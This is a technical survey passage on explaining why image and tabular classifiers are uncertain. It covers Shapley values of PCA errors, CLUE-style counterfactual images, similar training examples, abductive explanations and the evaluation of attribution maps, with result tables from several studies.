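A pixel can also have a large reconstruction error because another pixel is abnormal. *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (Takeishi, 2019) studies this problem for principal component analysis, which compresses data into a few weighted sums.

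Suppose $a$ is always twice $b$ in the training data, as in (2, 1). The model can output only points with this ratio, so it rebuilds any other input as the nearest such point. If $a$ rises to 7 while $b$ stays at 1, the model rebuilds the input as (6, 3). The error is 1 for $a$ and 2 for $b$, so $b$ has the larger error even though only $a$ changed.

Takeishi found the same effect in car data with 11 features. In one case he had altered a car's weight, but the largest error was in its engine size. Shapley values, which accounted for correlations between features, correctly identified the weight. Across 957 such trials, they also identified the altered feature more reliably than the errors did.

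Importance weights don't solve this problem, because they reflect what the classifier uses, not which value is abnormal. In the two-feature example, the pair (7, 1) breaks the usual ratio, but either lowering $a$ to 2 or raising $b$ to 3.5 would restore it, so the input alone doesn't determine which value is abnormal either.

### Whether unfamiliarity belongs to particular pixels

Any attribution method that satisfies completeness can divide a distance or a variance among pixels, but the result is useful only if the cause has a location in the image, as a hat does. If the cause is a missing object, it may have no location.

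In *PUAD*, Sugawara and Imamura (2024) call some anomalies "unpicturable". In one example, a bag of parts is missing a screw. The screw could have been almost anywhere in the bag, so the dataset marks the entire bag as abnormal. In another, a breakfast box contains three oranges instead of two oranges and an apple, and any of the three could be the one that should have been an apple.

One test of this idea used EfficientAD, a detector that maps the abnormal regions of an image and uses the map's highest value as the image's score. Adding a Mahalanobis distance computed from features averaged over the whole image, which contain no information about location, raised the AUROC from 0.694 to 0.811 for bags of screws and from 0.890 to 0.931 across all five kinds of product. EfficientAD alone had missed some anomalies because it could only find those that showed up at a particular place on its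 map.

A dress shown to a digit classifier poses the opposite problem, because nearly everything about it is unfamiliar. A map that highlights the whole dress is accurate but adds little to the score. Sometimes the sign of unfamiliarity is a map with no clear focus. In two examples from *NERO* (2025), which uses images of the digestive tract, relevance maps focused strongly on anatomical landmarks for familiar images but were weaker and more diffuse for unfamiliar conditions.

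*Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026) scores parts of an image separately instead of dividing a single score. It cuts the image into overlapping crops, computes an unfamiliarity score for each, and averages the scores where crops overlap. The resulting map shows which parts look unfamiliar by themselves, and its values don't have to add up to the score for the whole image. This could locate a strange object in an otherwise familiar scene. But if the crops are smaller than the bag of screws, each one may look normal even though a screw is missing.

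## The case for counterfactual images, similar examples and words

A missing pen stroke has no pixels of its own to highlight. Other causes of uncertainty, such as low contrast, affect every pixel in the image. In these cases, some researchers replace the attribution map with a changed version of the image that makes the classifier confident, similar images from the training data, or a sentence that names the cause.

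### Causes that don't occupy a region

In the two-pixel classifier, lowering the contrast of the confident input P darkens its bright pixel and brightens its dark one, for example from (2, 0) to (1.5, 0.5). The entropy rises from 0.090 to 0.365. With P as the baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes half of the increase, about 0.14, to each pixel. This map is accurate and complete, but two unrelated defects, a faint stroke and a smudge, would together produce the same one. In a low-contrast photograph, the scores would probably spread over most of the image, and a viewer would learn little from them.

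A missing stroke is difficult for a different reason. The pixels where it should be are black, and black pixels score zero against a black baseline. Perez and colleagues avoid this by generating a similar image that the classifier is confident about and comparing against that instead. Showing viewers the generated image may be more useful than showing them a map computed from it.

Antorán and colleagues make a similar point about LIME and SHAP, which they applied to handwritten digits that their classifier was unsure about. Both methods explain the contribution of features already in the image, so neither can show that adding a stroke would reduce the uncertainty. Both also require choosing a class to explain, which is awkward when several are about equally likely.

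Maps do suit some causes. Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image*, explain a competency score, which estimates the probability that a label is right. The score multiplies the probability of the predicted class, assuming the image is familiar, by the probability that the image is familiar. If these are 0.9 and 0.5, the score is 0.45. They compared five ways of finding the regions that lower it:

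- Crop the image into a grid and score each cell by itself.
- Score one segment at a time, with the rest of the image hidden.
- Alter one segment and check whether the score rises.
- Average the gradient of the score over each segment.
- Hide a segment, let an autoencoder fill it in, and measure the error.

On three datasets, they hand-labelled the pixels that showed something absent from the training data, then checked how well each method found those pixels. The last two methods did best and were also fast. But this test could not include causes such as excessive brightness, because no particular set of pixels would be the right answer. Pohland and Tomlin later gave this limitation as their reason for trying counterfactual images.

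### How CLUE changes an image

CLUE, the counterfactual method of Antorán and colleagues, searches for an image that resembles the original but has low uncertainty. Like the method of Perez and colleagues, it does this by adjusting the code of a variational autoencoder. If $g(z)$ is the image decoded from code $z$, and $x_0$ is the original, the search minimises

$$L(z) = H\big(g(z)\big) + \lambda\,\lVert g(z)-x_0\rVert_1$$

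The first term is the classifier's entropy for the decoded image. The second is the total absolute change in the pixels, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that sets how strongly to penalise changes. The method has five steps:

1. Encode the original image to get a starting code.
2. Decode the code, then compute the entropy and the distance from the original.
3. Calculate how $L$ changes with each number in the code, and adjust the code to lower it.
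4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 35 times, stopping early if $L$ hardly falls any more.
5. Subtract the original from the final image to get a difference image.

CLUE multiplies each pixel's difference by its own absolute value to keep small reconstruction errors from cluttering the difference image. A change of 0.8 becomes 0.64, while 0.1 becomes 0.01. The sign stays the same, so it still shows whether adding ink (positive) or removing ink (negative) at that pixel would make the classifier more certain.

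The autoencoder matters because pixels can change in many unhelpful ways. When Antorán and colleagues moved the pixels of an uncertain digit directly down the entropy gradient, they got a noisy image with low entropy. Some of the changed pixels are black in every digit. CLUE largely avoids this by changing only the code, which has 20 numbers for MNIST.

The two-pixel classifier can illustrate the trade-off in the objective. Let $\lambda$ be 0.1 and start from the conflicting input Q, at (2, 2).

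| Changed input | Entropy | Penalty | $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), no change | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| (2, 1), B's stroke halved | 0.365 | 0.1 | 0.465 |
| (2, 0), B's stroke removed | 0.090 | 0.2 | 0.290 |
| (4, 0), A's stroke doubled as well | 0.003 | 0.4 | 0.403 |

Removing B's stroke is the best of these options, and the difference image is (0, −4). For the blank input R, adding A's stroke also gives 0.290, with a difference image of (4, 0). The two difference images therefore distinguish conflicting evidence from missing evidence, which the Shapley values of entropy did not. However, removing A's stroke from Q is just as good as removing B's.

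Gradual search can also get stuck at its starting point. Reducing B's stroke only from 2 to 1.9 raises $L$ to 0.698, because entropy is flat at its peak while the penalty rises immediately. A search that takes small steps would therefore stay at Q. Antorán and colleagues suspect that something similar happens on MNIST, where the entropy term may be too weak to move the search far from its start. They see this partly as an advantage, because it leaves unimportant pixels unchanged.

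### Testing CLUE on data with known uncertainty

A change that lowers the classifier's entropy may only exploit a flaw in the classifier. To check for this, Antorán and colleagues needed data whose true uncertainty they knew. They trained a generative model on real data and treated its distribution as the true one. They then used labelled artificial examples from this model to train a new classifier and autoencoder for CLUE. After CLUE had changed an uncertain example, they used the generative model to compute how ambiguous the new version really was.

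This procedure measures aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty depends on the classifier, so the generative model can't supply its true value. They instead measured how much the change reduced the classifier's error, taking the correct labels from the generative model.

"Getting a CLUE" compared CLUE with two alternatives. One, a local version of Depeweg and colleagues' sensitivity analysis, takes a single step down the uncertainty gradient. The other, U-FIDO, hides selected pixels and lets a generative model fill them in. The first two columns of numbers below combine the uncertainty removed with the size of the change, where 0 is best and 1 is worst. The last two columns come from a separate test on real digits.

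| Method | Epistemic, artificial digits | Aleatoric, artificial digits | Entropy removed, real digits | Distance to nearest training digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.601 | 6.90 |
| U-FIDO | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.409 | 4.89 |
| CLUE | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.628 | 4.37 |

CLUE was clearly best on digits. The gradient step removed almost as much entropy from real digits, but the resulting images were much less like any training digit. A fall in entropy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is good unless the changed image is also realistic.

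On four tabular datasets, CLUE had the best score in only two of eight comparisons, and all three methods tied in another. The test may favour CLUE over the gradient step, because the model used as ground truth was itself a kind of variational autoencoder. Antorán and colleagues reply that U-FIDO would have had the same advantage.

### Several counterfactuals for one digit

A digit that could be a 4 or a 9 should have at least two good counterfactuals. Antorán and colleagues generated five for each of 11 uncertain digits by starting the search from slightly different codes. The counterfactuals belonged to different classes, though all resembled the original digit. In a few cases, the search did not lower the uncertainty much.

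Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, developed this idea further. Their first method, δ-CLUE, searches from many random starting points but keeps every code within a fixed distance of the original's code. Many of the resulting images were redundant, so their second method, ∇-CLUE, searches for $k$ counterfactuals together and rewards differences between them:

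$$L(z_1,\dots,z_k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i L(z_i) - \lambda_D\,D(z_1,\dots,z_k)$$

Here $D$ measures how diverse the codes are, and $\lambda_D$ sets the size of the reward. Increasing the reward made the sets more diverse by almost every measure tried, while average uncertainty rose only slightly. In one example, the easiest changes turned an ambiguous digit into one classified confidently as a 7 or one classified confidently as a 9. Together, the two results show the viewer both competing classes and what separates the original image from each.

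CLUE is also slow, at 4.7 seconds per digit in tests. A third method, GLAM-CLUE, learns one shift in the code that turns uncertain 4s into certain 4s, and applies it to each new uncertain 4 in about 0.02 seconds. The classifier still labelled 98% of the changed images "4", compared with 87% for CLUE, which doesn't aim for a particular class. But because every uncertain 4 gets the same shift, the shift shows what they typically lack and may miss what is odd about a particular one.

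Ley and colleagues tested these methods on digits, simple artificial symbols and credit data. They left larger photographs, such as those in CelebA, for later work, noting that pixel-by-pixel distance may not suit such images.

### Six planted causes

Pohland and Tomlin (2025), in *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, tested counterfactuals on images for which they knew why the classifier was unsure. One dataset shows a simulated lunar landscape, which a classifier divides into types of terrain, such as bumpy ground or the inside of a crater. The other shows German speed limit signs in seven classes, from 30 to 120 km/h.

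For each dataset, they collected 600 images with low competency scores, 100 for each of six causes. The spatial cause was something unfamiliar in the picture: astronauts or human-made structures on the moon, and signs for 20 km/h, a limit absent from the training data. For the other five, they took images with high scores and changed their brightness, contrast or saturation, added noise, or compressed them until they looked pixelated.

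Their competency score multiplies the classifier's confidence by the probability that the image is familiar, which they estimate from an autoencoder's reconstruction error. They compared five ways of generating a counterfactual with a high score:

- Image gradient descent changes the pixels to raise the score, with a penalty for looking different from the original.
- Feature gradient descent also changes the pixels, but with a penalty for changing the features that the classifier's last layer receives.
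- Autoencoder reconstruction simply encodes and decodes the image.
- Latent gradient descent adjusts the autoencoder's code to raise the score, much as CLUE does to lower entropy.
- Latent nearest neighbours finds the most similar code among a set of familiar images and decodes that one.

The table shows how often each method reached a high score. It also gives the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones. A lower distance means more realistic images. The unaltered low-competency images had distances of 10.8 for the moon and 29.8 for the signs.

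| Method | Success, moon | Success, signs | Distance, moon | Distance, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image gradient descent | 80.0% | 98.3% | 12.4 | 83.6 |
| Feature gradient descent | 81.3% | 95.8% | 11.0 | 80.1 |
| Autoencoder reconstruction | 88.7% | 74.7% | 2.6 | 8.7 |
| Latent gradient descent | 98.3% | 100% | 2.6 | 8.5 |
| Latent nearest neighbours | 99.5% | 91.3% | 2.5 | 9.2 |

Latent gradient descent was the most reliable method overall. Success rates alone would be misleading, because image gradient descent succeeded on almost every sign, but Pohland and Tomlin found that it generally didn't correct the true cause and that its changes were sometimes hard to see. The three methods that decode an image from a code often did correct the true cause. In the examples, they removed the astronauts and the noise, darkened overexposed pictures, and replaced the unfamiliar 2 of a "20" sign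 with a digit from a known limit.

The score is somewhat biased toward these three methods, because it falls when the autoencoder reconstructs an image badly, and an image that the same autoencoder produced is probably easy for it to reconstruct again. The appearance of the images is therefore better evidence than the success rate, but Pohland and Tomlin judged appearance by eye. For five of the six causes, they had the undamaged image and could have measured how closely each counterfactual restored it. That would have been a more direct test than the similarity and realism measures they used.

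### Putting the cause into words

A viewer still has to work out what changed between the two images. Pohland and Tomlin gave this task to LLaMA 3.2, a multimodal language model with 11 billion parameters. They described the training data and the competency score to the model, then asked it to explain the low score, either from the original image alone or from the original and a counterfactual. They checked each answer by hand against the planted cause.

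The next table shows the share of correct answers without a counterfactual and with one from latent nearest neighbours. The other two decoding methods gave similar averages.

| Cause | Moon, without | Moon, with | Signs, without | Signs, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 8% | 21% | 2% | 0% |
| Brightness | 1% | 7% | 4% | 12% |
| Contrast | 6% | 12% | 0% | 1% |
| Saturation | 1% | 14% | 0% | 11% |
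| Noise | 6% | 82% | 10% | 70% |
| Pixelation | 91% | 87% | 98% | 81% |
| Average | 18.8% | 37.2% | 19.0% | 29.2% |

Counterfactuals raise average accuracy, and Pohland and Tomlin conclude that they greatly improve the explanations, but most of the gain comes from noisy images. Without those images, accuracy on the signs was 20.8% without a counterfactual and 21.0% with one, while accuracy on the moon images rose from 21.4% to 28.2%. Without a counterfactual, the model may have answered "pixelation" for nearly every image, since always giving that answer would be right 16.7% of the time.

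The language model, LLaMA 3.2, rarely identified contrast or brightness as the cause of uncertainty, even when given a corrected image beside the original. These are among the causes that motivated the switch from maps to counterfactuals. The model also invented details and sometimes got the reason backwards. It dates from 2024, so a current model would probably compare the two images better.

After training on a few thousand images paired with correct explanations, the same model reached 98.2% on the moon images and 99.8% on the signs without a counterfactual. Adding one lowered the moon result to about 96%. This training requires someone to know the possible causes of uncertainty in advance. The results without a counterfactual also show that a model can learn to recognise noise or overexposure in a picture without knowing how the classifier responds to it. A model that does this would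 give the wrong explanation whenever a picture is noisy but the classifier is unsure for another reason.

### Changes that come from the generator

A counterfactual image depends on the network that generates it as well as on the classifier. Antorán and colleagues studied this by varying the size of CLUE's autoencoder. With small autoencoders, just encoding and decoding an uncertain digit greatly reduced its entropy. The classifier was more certain about the final images than about the originals, but the images contained unnecessary changes, and the difference images highlighted whatever the autoencoder couldn't reproduce. Larger autoencoders reached the same entropy with fewer changes.

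One can detect the problem by also measuring the entropy of the plain reconstruction. If entropy falls from 1.0 for the original to 0.4 for the reconstruction and 0.1 for the counterfactual, only 0.3 of the total reduction of 0.9 comes from the search. The other 0.6 comes from the autoencoder's failure to preserve the digit.

Pohland and Tomlin's reconstruction method deliberately relies on the same failure. This makes sense if the autoencoder was trained only on familiar images and so loses exactly what is unfamiliar, such as noise or an astronaut. But an autoencoder can also blur a thin stroke that the classifier recognizes easily, and the difference image would then highlight an irrelevant change.

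Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, argue that counterfactual methods that add their own encoders and generators neglect the classifier's features and decision boundaries. Their method, Mirror-CFE, uses the classifier's own features. It treats the boundary between two classes as a mirror, reflects the image's features to the other side, and converts the result into an image. This ties the change more closely to the classifier, but the conversion still requires a learned mapping from features to pixels, which could introduce errors. Mirror-CFE also explains how to change the class, whereas a method for explaining doubt would have to aim for high confidence.

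Sokol and colleagues instead express the desirable properties of a counterfactual in terms of uncertainty. One version of their explainer uses only uncertainty estimates, and another also uses the distance from the original.

Images that belong to none of the classes are even harder to explain with counterfactuals. Zhu and colleagues argue that a counterfactual has to make sense in terms of the possible classes, so it can't usefully explain an out-of-distribution image. For such an image, CLUE returns the most similar image that resembles the training data. Given a digit classifier and a picture of a dress, CLUE might return a 1, and the difference image would cover most of the dress. The classifier would be more confident about the 1, but that is hardly informative. Counterfactuals are better suited to the astronauts on the moon, because removing them leaves a familiar landscape.

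### Whether the change reveals the cause

Even a realistic change can make the classifier confident without reversing what made it unsure. Suppose noise makes a faint 7 hard to read. Removing the noise might restore confidence, but so might thickening the strokes and leaving the noise in place. A viewer who saw only the thickened 7 would wrongly conclude that faint strokes, rather than noise, had made the classifier unsure.

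Antorán and colleagues accept this limit and state that CLUE makes no causal assumptions about how the input's features depend on each other. In their data on criminal defendants, for example, the classifier's uncertainty about one woman fell when CLUE changed her prior convictions and the severity of the charge, but also when it changed her sex and age range instead. Both results describe the classifier correctly, so they don't single out one reason for its uncertainty.

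Planting a known cause of uncertainty in an image makes it possible to check whether a counterfactual repairs it. When Pohland and Tomlin did this with speed limit signs, image gradient descent gave 98.3% of the damaged signs an acceptable competency score, usually without repairing the damage. Realistic counterfactuals repaired it more often, which suggests that realism helps. In real use the cause is unknown, so a set of diverse counterfactuals is safer than a single one, because a change that appears in all of them is a better candidate for the cause.

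### Similar training images

Showing real training images requires no generator. Bhaskhar and colleagues suggest this for TRUST-LAPSE, which already stores training images for comparison. In their example, the network gives a handwritten 4 a high trust score of 0.97. The closest stored 4s look much like it and also have high trust scores, while the farthest ones look different and have low scores.

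These examples explain the score more directly than a map of the class logit, because the stored images are part of the calculation. They don't match the calculation exactly, since the Mahalanobis distance uses the average and spread of each class instead of individual images. The examples also let the user correct TRUST-LAPSE when it wrongly flags a good prediction, by adding representative images to the stored set or removing bad ones.

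TRUST-LAPSE needs few stored images to compute a good score. Its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images was 97.0% with 2% of the MNIST training data and 97.2% with the full set. An explanation may need more stored images, because the closest of 1,200 digits will often resemble the new digit less than the closest of 60,000.

When an input is ambiguous, the most useful neighbours may be the few whose labels differ from the majority. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes a tool that shows the training cases most similar to a new heartbeat recording. In one example, most of the 15 nearest neighbours are supraventricular beats, a type of abnormal heartbeat, but three are normal. Most of the 15, seemingly including the three normal ones, follow the same general pattern as the new recording, so the user can see that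 some of the uncertainty comes from normal beats that look abnormal. The user might then notice that one wave in the new recording is unusually low, as in the abnormal examples, and accept the label with more confidence.

Neighbours could help distinguish kinds of uncertainty in images as well. A digit that could be a 4 or a 9 should have close neighbours from both classes, while all the neighbours of a dress should look unlike it. But the viewer has to find the relevant difference, and the network's measure of similarity may rest on details people don't notice. Neighbours also can't show what a particular image would look like without its defect. When Ley and colleagues used the nearest confidently classified training digits as counterfactuals, these had low uncertainty but differed much more from the original than CLUE's images did.

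### Explanations that guarantee a confidence level

Another alternative is an abductive explanation, a minimal set of feature values that logically guarantees the predicted class. As long as those values stay fixed, the class stays the same whatever happens to the other features. In *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (June 2026) point out that this guarantees the class but not the classifier's confidence, and they propose explanations that guarantee both.

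Suppose each pixel's brightness in the two-pixel classifier can range from 0 to 2. Fixing $a=2$ is enough to keep the confident input P from being classified as B, but the probability of A falls to 0.5 if $b$ rises to 2. To guarantee a probability of at least 0.9, the explanation must also fix $b=0$, which raises the guaranteed probability to 0.982. The explanation for the confidence therefore includes the absence of B's stroke, even though the pixel for that stroke is black.

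The method starts with every feature fixed and tries releasing them one at a time. After each release, a solver finds the lowest confidence that any combination of the free features could produce. If this is below the threshold, the method fixes that feature again. The final set of fixed features is minimal, because releasing any one of them could let the confidence fall below the threshold.

Chagas and colleagues tested this on boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, using four tabular datasets with 10 to 57 features. For emails that the model put in the positive class of a spam dataset, the average confidence was 0.92, but ordinary abductive explanations guaranteed a confidence of only 0.52. Explanations with a strict threshold guaranteed 0.89 and used about 19 features instead of 13. Depending on the dataset and class, between 1% and 34% of explanations could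 guarantee higher confidence without becoming longer.

The method hasn't been tested on images, where the solver would have to consider every combination of hundreds or thousands of pixel values. Many of those combinations look like nothing in the training data, so an explanation might have to fix most of the image. The guarantee also can't exceed the confidence of the example, because the example always satisfies its own explanation. Chagas and colleagues' method can therefore show which features guarantee a confident prediction, but for an input like Q, with a probability of 0.5, no set of fixed pixels can guarantee more than 0.5. The explanation also doesn't identify what would have to change.

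## Whether attribution maps find known causes of doubt

Nobody knows which pixels in an ordinary photograph made a network unsure, so researchers can't check a map of its doubt directly. Instead, they use four main tests on images: removing the highest-scored pixels, checking whether the map highlights the right object, randomising the network's weights, and planting a cause of doubt to look for in the map. Only the last tests directly whether a map finds the reason for doubt. Maps for handwritten digits did badly on it in a broad recent evaluation, although that result is harder to interpret than it looks.

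### Removal tests

Uncertainty reduction curves test a map of uncertainty by removing the pixels it highlights, on the assumption that this should make the network more certain. Schiller and colleagues point out that removing pixels can also produce an image unlike the training data, which adds epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a smudge raises a digit's uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.5. If replacing the smudge with a blurred patch raises the uncertainty to 0.6, the map that highlighted the smudge gets a worse score even though it found the true cause.

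A fall in uncertainty can also be ambiguous. Q is the conflicting input to the two-pixel classifier. Erasing either of its strokes lowers the entropy by the same amount, so a map that highlights only A's stroke scores the same as one that highlights only B's.

It is unclear even whether removing the highlighted regions should raise or lower uncertainty. *Visualizing Uncertainty* predicts that removing regions with high vacuity, its measure of missing evidence, will reduce uncertainty, but it scores a rapid rise in vacuity as success. Erasing an unfamiliar object could lower uncertainty by removing a reason for doubt, while erasing part of a faint digit could raise it by removing some of the little evidence there was.

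How a test removes features can also determine which attribution method scores best. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that a removal test is itself an attribution method, since it scores features by the effect of removing them. They conclude that it measures how well two methods agree, not whether either is faithful. They demonstrated this with three methods on a text classifier that labels sentences positive or negative. Leave-one-out deletes each word in turn, Marg replaces it with likely alternatives, and HEDGE keeps a group of words and fills the rest of the sentence with padding. The table shows each method's score when the test changes words in one of these ways, with higher scores being better.

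| Change made by the test | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete important words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replace important words | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Pad out unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method scored best on the test that most resembled it. Image tests can similarly blur, grey out or fill in parts of the image, and this choice may be one reason Blur IG did so well in one study of uncertainty and so badly in another.

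One remedy is to replace a region with the same region from a matching image, which keeps the result realistic. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) recommends this in principle but couldn't use it to test detectors of AI-generated pictures, because repainting a region with an image generator adds the traces they detect.

### Localisation tests and confident images

Localisation tests check whether a map highlights the object that the label names. In the grid version, researchers combine several photographs of different classes into one image, draw the map for one class, and measure the share of positive scores that falls on that class's photograph. With four photographs, an evenly spread map gets 0.25.

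In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele used only photographs that the network classified with at least 0.99 confidence. The test needs this filter because it assumes that each photograph contains strong evidence for its own class and little for the others. If the network gave similar probabilities to "husky" and "wolf" for a husky photograph, the photograph could contain real evidence for "wolf", and the test would give a lower score to a map that correctly showed that evidence.

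Even with the filter, that assumption may not hold, because two breeds of dog share many features. Rao and colleagues therefore built a stricter version in which each photograph has its own classification layer. One photograph can't affect another's scores, so any attribution of one photograph's score to another photograph is certainly wrong.

Gradient maps and Integrated Gradients were almost perfect on this stricter test, and occlusion also did well. High scores were to be expected, because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is zero and covering the photograph changes nothing. On the ordinary grid, the gradient-based maps were noisy from pixel to pixel, and positive scores were almost as likely outside the right photograph as inside it. Smoothing the Integrated Gradients maps helped a great deal. The stricter test can show that a method avoids pixels with no influence, but not that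 it ranks the influential ones correctly, as an explanation of doubt would need to.

Other studies filter by correctness instead of confidence. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) computed localisation scores only for correctly classified photographs, because the hand-drawn boxes mark the true class. Their 150 photographs per dataset included 50 with a confidence below 0.3 and 50 with a confidence between 0.4 and 0.6, so a localisation test can include doubtful predictions even when it excludes mistaken ones.

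But the box still marks the object, not the reason for doubt. If a leash makes a network unsure whether a photograph shows a dog, a map that highlights the dog and ignores the leash gets a perfect score. Nguyen and colleagues also noticed that heatmaps often highlighted only the main object, whether the prediction was right or wrong.

Ju and colleagues go further and recommend excluding low-confidence predictions from stability tests. These tests make a small change to an input and count it against the attribution method if the map changes a lot. Ju and colleagues object that the network's reasoning may have changed even if its label hasn't. To show this, they trained a text classifier that first selects some of the words and then bases its label only on those. For 31.8% of the sentences, they could replace 10% of the words with similar ones and get the same label from a completely different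 selection.

They expect such changes to be more common when a model is unsure. Leaving out those cases makes the test fairer to the attribution method, but it also removes the cases where people most need to know whether the map is reliable. A method that scores well when the model is confident may work just as well when the model is unsure, but these tests provide little evidence that it does.

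### Recent scores for the four methods

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares many attribution methods on 565 ImageNet photographs with exact object outlines. It excluded photographs only if the object fell outside the crop, so its averages should include some uncertain predictions. The methods include gradient magnitude, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, and DeepLift with the Rescale rule. Occlusion wasn't tested, but the closest substitute is KernelSHAP, which also hides patches of the image.

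| Network and method | Attribution on the object | Top pixel on the object | Removal (lower is better) | Change under noise (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, gradient magnitude | 0.522 | 0.738 | 10.96 | 0.947 |
| VGG-16, Integrated Gradients | 0.550 | 0.770 | 11.89 | 0.917 |
| VGG-16, DeepLift | 0.542 | 0.701 | 9.32 | 0.948 |
| VGG-16, KernelSHAP | 0.559 | 0.954 | 12.82 | 0.736 |
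| ResNet-50, gradient magnitude | 0.481 | 0.556 | 5.91 | 1.072 |
| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients | 0.510 | 0.635 | 5.83 | 0.947 |
| ResNet-50, DeepLift | 0.543 | 0.727 | 5.29 | 1.000 |
| ResNet-50, KernelSHAP | 0.558 | 0.965 | 5.81 | 0.688 |

The removal column gives the average class logit as the test replaces the highest-scored 20% of the image, so its values are comparable only within one network. The last column gives the average size of the change in a map when the study added a little random noise to the image, divided by the size of the original map. Most of these values are close to 1, which means the change was about as large as the original map.

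No method was best on every measure. On VGG-16, Integrated Gradients placed more attribution on the object than gradient magnitude or DeepLift did, but it had the worst removal score of the three. DeepLift had the best removal score on both networks. KernelSHAP's lead in the second column is partly an artefact, since it gives every pixel in a patch the same score and is counted as correct if any part of its top patch touches the object.

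All these maps explain a class logit. The averages combine doubtful and confident predictions, so a method could fail on most of the doubtful ones and still score well.

### Randomising the weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced another test, which replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. A map that explains what the network learned should change as a result.

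Some maps keep much of their structure after the network is randomised. *Playing the Network Backward* found a rank correlation of 0.454 between maps made before and after randomisation, using one form of layer-wise relevance propagation on a vision transformer. Another form gave 0.341 on VGG-16. Yet the calculation behind the maps had changed almost completely. The trained network and its randomised version were about as different as two random networks in the internal paths along which these methods pass attribution from the output back to the pixels.

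This test can only rule out maps as explanations of doubt. If a map looks the same whatever the network has learned, it can't show what this particular network is unsure about. But a map that changes could depend on every weight and still highlight the wrong stroke.

### Planting a known cause

Researchers can plant a cause of doubt and check whether an attribution method finds it. According to Schiller and colleagues, Brown and Talbert did this with an artificial table of two features, each limited to a fixed range in the training data. They moved a feature outside its range and counted how often it had the highest uncertainty score. Pohland and Tomlin planted six causes of doubt in images, but they used them to test counterfactuals.

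In March 2026, Schiller and colleagues included a planting test in a wider evaluation of maps that attribute uncertainty itself. They used two datasets, Wine Quality and MNIST. For Wine Quality, a network with two hidden layers of 50 units predicted a wine's quality rating from 11 measurements. For MNIST, a network with two convolutional blocks and two layers of 50 units predicted the digit.

Schiller and colleagues trained each network on five different splits of the data and evaluated 100 randomly chosen examples per split. Most MNIST digits are easy, so this random sample also consists mostly of confident predictions, and the paper notes that the measured uncertainty was low.

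The researchers measured uncertainty as the variance of one network's outputs over many runs, with either random units (Monte Carlo dropout) or random connections (Monte Carlo dropconnect) switched off. For digits, the output is the probability of the predicted class. To save computation, they applied dropconnect only to the last layer but dropout to every linear layer, so a difference between the two methods' results could come from the number of layers affected.

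Schiller and colleagues made the maps with the diagonal version of Bley and colleagues' covariance method, which scores a feature by how much its attribution varies between runs. For both datasets, they computed attributions with layer-wise relevance propagation, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input. They added SHAP and LIME for wine, and GradientSHAP for digits. They included SHAP and LIME because both rely on random sampling, which the theory behind the covariance method doesn't allow. Both should therefore score poorly on good metrics.

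### The eight metrics

Two of the measures below come in two versions, one using cosine similarity and one using rank correlation, which makes eight metrics in all.

- Feature flipping is a removal test. It replaces the highest-scored features with plausible values (for wine) or blurs them (for digits) and measures the area under the uncertainty curve.
- Repeatability compares the maps of the same input from different random seeds.
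- Relative input stability divides the relative change in the map by the relative change in the input. It uses 50 slightly altered copies of each input and keeps those whose uncertainty differs by less than 0.05 from the original's.
- Complexity is the entropy of the scores, which is low when a few features have most of the attribution.
- Relative rank improvement is the planting test. It measures whether an altered feature moves up the ranking.
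- Uncertainty conveyance similarity compares the map with a formula for how much each score should vary.

The formula in the last metric follows from how dropout works. If dropout switches off each unit with probability $p$, and unit $j$ has activity $a_j$, then the variance of pixel $i$'s score $R_i$ is approximately

$$u_i \approx p(1-p)\sum_j \left(\frac{\partial R_i}{\partial a_j}\right)^2 a_j^2$$

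A high similarity means that the map reflects the randomness dropout added to the network, but the highlighted pixels may not have made the image hard to classify.

For the planting test, Schiller and colleagues moved one wine measurement at a time to four standard deviations above its average. In each digit image, they inverted 25 patches, so that black pixels became white and white pixels became black. If $r_i$ is the feature's rank before the change and $r_i'$ its rank afterwards, with rank 1 for the highest score, the improvement is

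$$\mathrm{RRI}_i = \frac{r_i - r_i'}{r_i}$$

A feature that moves from 10th place to 2nd gets 0.8.

### Good scores on wine, poor scores on digits

The next table shows the results for Integrated Gradients, the only one of the four methods from the start of this comparison that Schiller and colleagues tested.

| Metric | Wine, dropout | Wine, dropconnect | Digits, dropout | Digits, dropconnect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
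| Feature flipping (lower is better) | 1.119 | 0.891 | 0.749 | 0.503 |
| Repeatability, cosine | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.986 | 0.984 |
| Repeatability, rank | 0.967 | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Relative input stability (lower is better) | 25.9 | 35.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Complexity (lower is better) | 1.704 | 1.624 | 3.954 | 3.748 |
| Relative rank improvement | 0.719 | 0.695 | −0.339 | −0.327 |
| Conveyance similarity, cosine | 0.916 | 0.994 | 0.548 | 0.992 |

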